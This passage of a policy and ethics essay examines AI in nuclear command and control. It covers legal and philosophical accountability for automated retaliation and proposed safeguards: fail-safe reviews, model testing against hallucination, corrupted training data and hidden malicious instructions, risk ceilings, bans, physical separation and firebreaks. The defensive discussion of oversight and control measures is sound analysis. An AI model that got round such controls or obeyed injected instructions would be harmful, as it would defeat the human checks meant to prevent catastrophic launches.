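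Article 57 of the protocol covers changes of this kind by requiring an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Somebody therefore has to watch for those changes. Su and colleagues note that American policy requires the defense secretary to approve nuclear plans and the plans to comply with international law. This is a useful check on a plan's assumptions, although the lawyers also have to rely on assumed facts.

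The president's lawyers could answer that courts judge commanders on what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unjustified destruction in northern Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him there. Timed bombs also go off after the person who set them has left, and they are not always illegal.

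These points are fair, and they show that deciding in advance is not unlawful in itself. But the president, unlike Rendulic, was judging a situation he could only imagine, and he did not arrange for anyone to compare it with the real one. The president's defence weakens the longer the system stays on and the more targets it covers. Limiting the response to isolated missile silos would make the civilian harm more predictable, though many of those silos would be empty after a real attack.

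Another possible justification is reprisal, a normally unlawful act meant to force an enemy to stop breaking the laws of war. Some states told the Court that nuclear reprisals could be lawful. The Court did not decide the point, but said any such reprisal would have to be proportionate. According to the ICRC's study, a reprisal must also respond to a serious violation, be a last resort, come from a decision at the highest level of government and end once the enemy complies. When Britain joined the protocol, it reserved a right to take reprisals, but only after a formal warning and a decision at that level.

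A system built to retaliate after the government has been killed has trouble meeting these conditions, because there may be no one left to give the warning, decide that other measures have failed, or notice that the enemy has stopped. A leader could try to satisfy some of them in advance by publishing a warning and approving the response, but could not know then whether the enemy would comply.

### The responsibility gap

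Some philosophers think learning machines create a deeper problem, that nobody deserves the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by specifying in the operating manual what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

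A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways no manual describes. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

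Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war in *Killer robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not control what it learned, and may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

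The argument applies less strongly to Perimeter, which probably relies on fixed rules. If it misfired while working as designed, Matthias would hold its operators responsible. The argument is also weaker for the invented system, because only its blast-recognition model learned from data and the manual disclosed that model's weakness. Sparrow himself says that responsibility moves to whoever deploys a weapon despite a disclosed limitation. Anthropic's warning to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare could likewise be evidence against an official who ignored it.

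Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's responsibility gap even for more capable machines. They compare the robots to child soldiers. A child may understand too little to be fully responsible for a killing, but that does not excuse the commander who armed him. Giving a dangerous task to something not competent to do it is negligence, and whoever does so is responsible for the outcome.

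Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for deaths caused by robots as engineers do for a bridge. The builder must meet a required level of reliability, an official must inspect the work, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of them is responsible. If a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps no one is, because the money needed to build for that flood could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller accept that robots will likewise cause some deaths for which nobody deserves blame.

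Their account fits the invented case better than Sparrow's. A large conventional explosion during a military crisis is more likely than a 300-year flood, so the designer and the official should have prepared for it.

It is less clear how anyone would set the required reliability for a retaliation system. Engineers have records of past floods, and drug regulators can count side effects across thousands of patients to tell whether a malaria drug causes hallucinations more often than it should. Nobody can collect similar statistics on mistaken nuclear launches, and most of the people at risk live abroad and have not agreed to that risk. An official who claimed that a launch was an unavoidable accident would therefore have trouble showing that the risk had been acceptable.

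Champagne and Tonkens propose a different remedy in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, in which a person of high standing accepts "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. A president who had to sign such a statement might hesitate longer before switching the system on, and that is probably the proposal's main value. After a launch, the statement would be of little use if the president were dead, and no penalty would come close to matching the harm.

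Giving up learning machines also seems more realistic for nuclear launch than Matthias thought it was in general, because no nuclear-armed state is known to depend on a learned model to launch its weapons. Matthias saw a choice between giving up the machines and accepting the responsibility gap. He thought giving them up was unrealistic because society depends on them so heavily, which may be true of lifts and medical software.

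### Kavka's paradox

A president who switches on a retaliation system may hope that it never fires. The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked whether that hope can justify the threat, first in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) and then in a book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987).

He imagines a state that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. The intention would very probably work. If it failed, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people for no sufficient reason. Each of the following statements then seems true, but they contradict one another:

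- It would be wrong to retaliate.
- It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
- If an act would be wrong, it is wrong to form the intention to do it.

Kavka rejects the last statement in cases like this. An intention usually matters because it leads to the act, but a deterrent intention also changes what other people do, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place.

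Others give up the second statement. Anthony Kenny argues that nobody can be certain deterrence will work, and that without certainty the intention is wrong. James Sterba points out that a gunman who threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money also expects not to have to shoot, and he is plainly in the wrong. Kavka replies that the gunman is not preventing a grave injustice, so the comparison omits the main reason for the nuclear threat.

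David Gauthier rejects the first statement, at least as a claim about rationality. He argues that if forming the intention is rational, so is carrying it out. Kavka answers with a puzzle. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon, which will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so although you had an excellent reason to form the intention, by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. The example is persuasive, and it applies even more strongly to retaliation, because carrying out that intention would harm other people.

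Kavka points out that a good person could not simply decide to intend a massacre. He would have to corrupt himself until he was capable of it, or pass the decision to vengeful people or a machine. A machine therefore lets a leader make the threat without becoming someone who would carry it out. Douglas Lackey argued that setting up such a machine is morally the same as intending the massacre. Kavka grants that this may be true but draws the opposite conclusion. The machine intends nothing, and its owner intends only to prevent an attack, at some risk. Whether he acts wrongly depends mainly on how that risk compares with the danger he prevents.

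The invented case suggests that setting a machine to retaliate is not equivalent to intending to retaliate. A president who intended to retaliate could have heard about the depot and done nothing, but the machine fired. The machine therefore adds the risk of retaliating against an attack that never happened, and anyone weighing harms and benefits as Kavka does has to count that risk. People act on false alarms too, but they can sometimes discover the mistake in time.

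In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), David Lewis accepts Kavka's logic but thinks it is irrelevant to actual nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a leader would not know how much of his country was left, or whether a counterattack might destroy unfired missiles and save some of it. The leader could honestly intend to retaliate only if it seemed right at the time. Lewis thinks this would be enough to deter any adversary, so nobody needs to intend a useless massacre.

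Retaliating "only if it seems right at the time" is the most convincing answer for a human commander, but it does not transfer to a machine because it requires someone to be there at the time. Lewis mentions automatic retaliation only in passing, as one way to deter without intending to retaliate. But he says that officers who would fire whether or not it was right would be a danger to mankind and should lose their posts at once. A machine that fires whenever its conditions are met would behave the same way as those officers.

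The International Court of Justice held that if using force in a given case would be unlawful, threatening to use it is also unlawful. This is close to the statement that Kavka rejects. His distinction between forming an intention and acting on it might excuse a leader morally but would give him no legal defence.

### The same false report in other systems

The depot explosion would have had different effects under the real and proposed arrangements.

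| Arrangement | What would probably follow the false report | Who could answer for a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, with officers at the last step | Its sensors also look for light and radiation, so they might not react; if they did, officers would decide | The leader who gave permission, if alive, and to a lesser extent the officers |
| American instructions of 1959–60 | A general would have to authenticate the attack and find the Joint Chiefs unreachable | The general and the president |
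| British letters | Little, because the commander could keep listening for signs of a surviving state | The commander, for his conclusion; the prime minister, for the instruction |
| North Korean law | Unknown; an officer could mistake a conventional explosion for an attack on the command system | Kim in principle, but perhaps only the officer in practice |
| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | A launch, if the algorithms agreed | The president, with the engineers and officials who approved the software |

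A person is easiest to hold responsible when he had time to decide and a real choice. The British commander has the most time, and if his letter leaves the decision to him, he also has the most choice. In automatic mode, responsibility falls mainly on people who acted long before the launch, so investigators would need the design records, test results and warnings that reached the president. That evidence might stay secret or be destroyed in a nuclear war.

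### Who would be left to judge

Democracies usually judge their leaders afterwards, through elections, inquiries and trials. A nuclear launch could make all of these impossible. If the neighbour in the invented case had nuclear weapons, it might well retaliate within the hour, and the president's own voters would be among the victims. The courts and parliaments that would hold the president to account are most likely to survive if the mistake is a smaller one.

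Even if the courts survived, they might not hear a case against the president over the launch. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. One of these would probably cover commanding the armed forces. Congress could still impeach a president and remove them from office, though that would be a mild penalty for a launch that killed 200,000 people.

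The case for judging the rule beforehand is stronger because it may be impossible to judge the launch afterwards. The usual reason for leaving nuclear decisions to one person is that a missile attack allows no time for debate, but this does not apply to a rule written months or years earlier. A legislature has time to decide whether a machine may take the last step in a launch, who may switch it on and whether the permission should expire.

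Governments would have good reason to keep sensor thresholds and target lists secret, but they could disclose whether a person makes the final decision. A committee could examine the details in private, though its members could not explain their votes to the public.

If the British Parliament insisted on reading the letters of last resort, a prime minister could no longer order restraint in secret. But Parliament could debate whether the letters should exist, and which choices they may contain, without asking what any prime minister has written.

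A vote would not make a dangerous rule safe. North Korea's assembly approved automatic retaliation unanimously, and a frightened democratic legislature might do the same. Voters can also remove a leader whose commitments then remain in force. Each new British prime minister has to write new letters of last resort, but a rule built into a machine stays in force until someone changes it, even if the new leader was never asked to approve it.

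Even the best procedure would give no say to most of the people it puts at risk. The 200,000 people killed in the invented case lived in another country and had no vote on the president, the system or the target. The president's own voters could authorise him to accept risks on their behalf, but they could not consent for people in another country.

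## Safeguards that could be checked

A legislature can judge a retaliation rule in advance only if it can find out whether the armed forces are following it. An inspector can check little if the rule requires only "human control". But an inspector could test whether a warning crew can finish its assessment with the AI switched off, in the time a real attack would allow. Several proposals try to turn human control into testable requirements like this one. Most would be much easier for a country's own government to check than for a rival.

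### Fail-safe reviews

The US Air Force once used "fail-safe" for a plan to get its bombers airborne during an alert. In a memorandum quoted by the European Leadership Network (2025), the service's chief of staff explained that the bombers would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. Perimeter differs in that silence from the leadership is one of the conditions for launch.

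A fail-safe review is a state's own examination of how its nuclear systems could cause unintended, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States has carried out two. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney commissioned the first, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, chaired it. Its report is public only in redacted form. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes two kinds of device the committee considered. Coded locks would keep a submarine crew from using its weapons without a code from outside. Destruct devices would let the United States destroy its own missiles after launch, which would partly address the fact that they cannot be recalled.

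The Pentagon added the coded devices to its missile submarines, probably by 1996 or 1997. Little public information exists about what became of the destruct devices. An enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it to stop American retaliatory missiles in flight, which may help explain the secrecy.

Congress ordered the second review in the defense authorisation act for fiscal 2022. The review covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess attacks. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* lists false warnings among the dangers the review was meant to address. The reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. Neither the findings nor how much attention the reviewers gave to AI appears to be public.

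In September 2026 Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that include AI. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), she argues that past reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, human judgment was central to decisions, and engineers could adequately test a technology. These assumptions may not hold for AI. She also wants reviewers to look beyond NC3 to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 came from intelligence analysis, so a review confined to the launch system would have missed its cause.

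The proposal's main political advantage is that a state can review its own systems without a treaty or a partner. APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports workshops on the idea with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, but lists none in Russia, Israel or North Korea.

A government that reviews itself can appoint friendly reviewers, classify everything and ignore the advice. The 1992 review partly answers this objection, because outsiders could trace one of the issues it studied from the committee to changes on the submarines. The 2024 review has left no similar public record. Congress could create one by requiring the Pentagon to publish how many recommendations it has accepted and how many are overdue, without describing any of the weaknesses. Such a rule would work only in a country whose legislature can hold its military to account.

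### Testing the software and its users

The two American reviews were more than 30 years apart, and commercial AI models change within months. A risk-assessment framework would apply to each model before it entered service. The most detailed proposal is FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. STRATCOM, the National Nuclear Security Administration and three Pentagon offices would write the standard together. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office would then apply it. The memo proposes testing three things:

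- How often the model invents false information, using data like those it would handle in service. Public benchmarks would not be enough.
- How operators use the model when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.
- How the model and its operators respond to known kinds of attack, such as corrupted training data or malicious instructions hidden in the input.

More than 60 specialists discussed similar ideas at a meeting in Washington in February 2026. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the discussion, favours evaluating people and software as a team. Participants called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. Certifying a model for one task is therefore weak evidence that it will perform well on another.

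Tests like these can show whether crews meet a moderate standard. Suppose the Pentagon required crews to accept fewer than one in 100 of the software's false alarms. If crews rejected the false alarms in all of 300 realistic trials, that would be fairly good evidence that they met the standard, because crews who accepted one in 100 would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing so. A warning center could run that many trials, but it would have to hide them among routine work, since crews who expect a trick are more careful.

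It would be a breach to use a model without a completed assessment, or to keep it in service after it had failed one. Congress could ask for the paperwork in either case. But the memo sets no pass marks, and STRATCOM would help judge software it wants to use. The Pentagon's operational test office could run the trials instead, if it survives the proposed cut to its budget.

The memo would also put the AI office and DARPA, the military research agency, on the Nuclear Weapons Council or one of its subcommittees. AI specialists would probably have more influence over warning software if they sat on the separate council that oversees NC3.

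### A numerical ceiling

Another proposal, from Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), is that states keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, with each state deciding how to meet that limit. The United States and China would agree on this limit first, then try to bring in other countries.

The model for these safeguards is the regulation of nuclear power plants. American regulators used to require particular safety features without working out how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study estimated those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The commission explains the approach with the example of a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip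 cord or an automatic device.

The proposed ceiling for nuclear launch is ten times stricter, but it applies to each state every year, so the risk accumulates. If *n* states each have an annual probability *p* of an accidental launch, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

The expression in brackets is the chance that one state gets through one year safely, and the exponent is the total number of such years. With nine states, the results are:

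| Annual probability in each state | Chance of an accident in 50 years | Chance of an accident in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0045% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.045% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.45% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 59% |

At the proposed ceiling, the chance of an accident over a century is about 1 in 11,000. An annual risk of 1 in 1,000 makes an accident more likely than not.

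States will not all be equally careful. If eight of them met the ceiling and the ninth had an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of an accident over a century would be about 9.5 percent, nearly all of it from the ninth. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore leave most of the danger in place if the least safe system belonged to another state. The formula treats every year and every state as independent, but one state's alert can put another on alert, so the dangerous years would tend to coincide.

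To estimate *p*, Saltini and Pan would use event trees, which follow a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model reports a nonexistent attack once in ten years. Backup systems fail to correct the report one time in 100, operators then fail to catch it one time in 100, and leaders who receive it order a launch one time in 100. The annual probability is

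0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

which is exactly the ceiling of 1 in 10,000,000. Now suppose the operators rely on a summary by the same model, so they miss half of the errors that reach them. The result rises to 0.000005, or 50 times the ceiling, because of one changed assumption. A complete assessment would add up the results for every kind of fault that could start such a sequence.

### Why nobody knows the probability

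Reactor engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, but the only direct record on accidental nuclear launches is that none is known to have happened. The nine nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. By the usual statistical rule, 500 years without an accidental launch rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual risk per state above about 0.6 percent, or 1 in 170. To support a figure of 1 in 10,000,000 in the same way, the nine states would need more than three million years without an accidental launch.

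Engineers can test the parts separately and multiply the results, as in the event tree, but a learned model makes this harder. Developers have few real crises to test it on, and retraining can make earlier test results unreliable. An enemy may also look for inputs that make the model fail, so the failure rate depends partly on what the enemy knows. The probability assigned to the operators will also change as they gain or lose trust in the software.

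It is also hard to know where the tree should begin. Shanahan wants leaders to examine the conventional weapons, intelligence systems and computer networks around nuclear command as well as its traditional components. An error in any of them could start a sequence that the engineers had not included. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) writes that engineers and social scientists cannot solve the problem separately.

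Saltini and Pan accept that such methods handle human and organisational failings poorly, and they would keep layers of backup systems whatever the estimate. They also concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They argue that the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is inadequate by itself.

That is a good reason to fund the research, but a poor basis for a treaty limit. A government that wanted to install a system could choose optimistic inputs until the total fell below the limit. Other states could detect this only by seeing its event trees, which would also show them the weak points of its command system.

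A comparison would be more practical. The same paper proposes a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. Engineers could run the old warning software and its replacement on the same recorded data and simulated attacks, then count the false alarms and missed attacks. They would not need to know the absolute risk to reject a replacement that did worse. The result would hold only for the situations tested, but an inspector could repeat the test.

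### Bans on named functions

A state could also forbid certain uses of AI regardless of their error rate. It might bar a learned model from generating a launch order, or from transmitting one that no person had approved. Congress could enact such a ban, and the Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would enact part of it.

In a July 2026 speech, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans or revise them during a war. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover any autonomous craft able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise avoid it by calling its craft conventional.

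To comply, a military would need to list every program that handles an order or a target, and the functions each may perform. An auditor who found a model performing a forbidden function could establish a breach without estimating how dangerous the function was.

The effect of a ban would depend on its wording. Every launch order travels through machines, so a ban on "transmitting" one has to specify what the machine may not do. A ban on any use of AI in transmission would block the Air Force's idea of having AI choose the safest route for a message, while a ban limited to orders that no person had approved would allow it. Perimeter seems to run on fixed rules, so a ban would probably have to cover any machine, not only AI, to apply to its reported automatic mode.

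AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi gave up nothing when they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, because no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. This is a reason to doubt that such bans matter. Yet Soviet officials seriously considered a fully automatic system, and Lowther and McGiffin have proposed an automatic mode for the United States, so a ban that requires no sacrifice from today's leaders could still restrain a later one. The article is right that the easiest ban to agree on would change the fewest current programs. A ban on AI targeting would change more, and militaries would resist it harder.

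A model could also acquire a forbidden function gradually. Staff might adopt a program to sort satellite images, then use it to rank threats, and later to suggest responses. FAS recommends that any tool be reviewed, tested and authorised again when it moves to a more sensitive function. Auditors could compare the list of approved functions with the computer logs to find tools that had moved without these steps.

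### Physical separation and a second warning channel

A ban is easier to trust if the equipment makes a breach difficult. In the same speech, Kimball proposed that AI warning software stay physically disconnected from launch authority. No cable or radio link would run from the model to the equipment that sends orders, so a person would have to carry any information between them. An inspector could trace the connections, and engineers could test the separation by trying to send a command from the model to that equipment.

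This would be difficult in the American system, because most NC3 components also serve conventional forces. The Arms Control Association warns that a mistake in configuring software meant mainly for conventional operations could cause accidental nuclear use.

Separation prevents a model from launching a missile, but an officer who believes the model's false report can still pass it on. Guarding against that requires a second warning channel with its own sensors, software and display. Two drills would show whether the channels were independent. In the first, supervisors would switch off the AI and time the crew's assessment. In the second, they would feed a simulated attack into one channel and see whether it appeared in the other. The American system of 1979 would have failed the second drill, because one set of false data reached several command centers.

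Su and colleagues propose a way to shut down AI in nuclear systems, an idea they take from AI companies' commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The first drill would also test this proposal, because a shutdown switch makes a warning center safer only if its crew can work without the model.

Planners could object that a second channel costs money and may delay a response, and that requiring both channels to agree would make the state miss more real attacks. The state could instead wait and keep checking when the channels disagree. Waiting is an acceptable risk for a state whose submarines can retaliate later. A state that expects to lose most of its weapons in the first strike would have more reason to act on either channel alone.

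### The Firebreaks project

The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are working on a menu of such measures, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". Specialists in AI and nuclear operations are to draft specific policies, and the project will then use tabletop exercises to judge whether they suit the United States. Experts on other nuclear-armed states will consider whether the policies would work in those countries.

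The finished menu does not appear to be public yet. Kimball's speech, which drew on his colleagues' research for the project, gives the clearest indication of what it may contain. He called for automated "tripwires" or "firebreaks" in command systems that would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a person had approved it.

Engineers could test a firebreak by sending it simulated orders without the required approval and checking that it rejects every one. They would also have to send it valid orders over damaged links, because a firebreak that stopped a genuine order would violate the "always" half of always/never. Any lock carries this risk, and the United States accepted it when it put coded devices on its submarines in the 1990s. But a firebreak gives no protection if the person who approves the order believes a false warning.

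Tabletop exercises can show where officials misunderstand a rule or would be tempted to evade it, but not how often the software would fail. The safeguards would therefore still need the kind of technical testing the FAS memo describes.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) lists options including technical talks on firebreaks among nuclear-armed states, regular reports by military officials on their use of AI, and independent audits. It does not specify who would appoint the auditors. American auditors could answer to Congress, but a Russian or Chinese general would be unlikely to accept them.

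### What rivals could verify

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, inspectors could also count the warheads on selected missiles, but these inspections stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Software offers nothing comparable to count. A military can copy a model in minutes and replace it overnight, so even an inspector who saw the code could not be sure that the same version would be running the next day.

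An inspector could record a model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from its file, during testing. A matching fingerprint later would show that the file had not changed, without revealing its contents. It would not show what the model was connected to or whether another model was running elsewhere.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits on AI altogether and stress how much it could amplify a state's power. If they are right about its power, a state that obeyed a ban could fall behind a rival that cheated. This is a serious objection to limits on AI for intelligence or targeting, but a much weaker one to a ban on letting a model send a launch order, because the cheater would gain little military power and would risk starting a war by mistake. The main exception is a state that wants to frighten an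 opponent with an automated threat.

Without full verification, states could still do a good deal through confidence-building measures, which make governments less likely to misread one another even if they limit no weapons. *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a State Department-sponsored study from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes several for AI in nuclear command. The measures available to rivals differ in how much they reveal.

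| Measure | What a rival learns | What stays hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Which uses a state says it forbids | Whether it is telling the truth | Embarrassment if a leak contradicts it |
| Exchange of test methods | How a state looks for failures | Whether it runs the tests, and the results | Clues about the failures that worry it |
| Observable procedure | What forces or officials actually do | The software behind their behaviour | Less freedom or readiness |
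| Inspection | Connections and equipment at one site on one day | Other sites and later changes | Secrets that could help an attacker |

Declarations are the easiest safeguard to adopt, and Su and colleagues suggest that the UN Security Council could endorse them. They would be more useful if they described particular systems. For example, Russia could declare that officers must always take Perimeter's last step. Outsiders could not confirm that the automatic mode was off, but a later leak or defector could expose a specific lie more easily than a vague one.

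If states exchanged test methods, their engineers could compare how they check for false alarms without handing over a model or its results. They would also have to define their terms. The American committee of 1992 raised the idea of a joint lexicon of command terms with Russia, according to NTI, and governments still disagree about what "human control" means. A state could describe an excellent test and never use it, though its engineers might find that hard to hide from foreign specialists who asked detailed questions.

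States can avoid the problem of inspecting each other's software by agreeing on rules for conduct that other states can see. Su and colleagues point to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one in 1972 on incidents at sea and one in 1989 on dangerous military activities. Similar rules could govern how underwater drones behave around another state's submarines, whether a person or software steers them. Su and colleagues also suggest hotlines for incidents that involve AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. Each side could test a hotline by calling it and timing the answer.

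Inspections would provide the strongest evidence about a single site. An inspector could trace the cables in a warning center and watch a crew work with the AI off, but would also learn the building's layout and the crew's habits. A state that keeps its source code from rivals has the same reason to keep their inspectors out of the room where the code runs. Inspectors from the state's own legislature or audit office pose less risk, so the drills and cable checks are realistic mainly when a state inspects its own sites.

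A physical delay would be easier for rivals to trust. If a state stores its warheads in a depot away from its missiles, no software can launch a nuclear strike within minutes, and foreign satellites might see trucks moving the warheads back. In a crisis, however, both sides might rush to put the warheads back on, which could look like preparation for an attack. The method also does not work for submarines on patrol, which carry their warheads with them.
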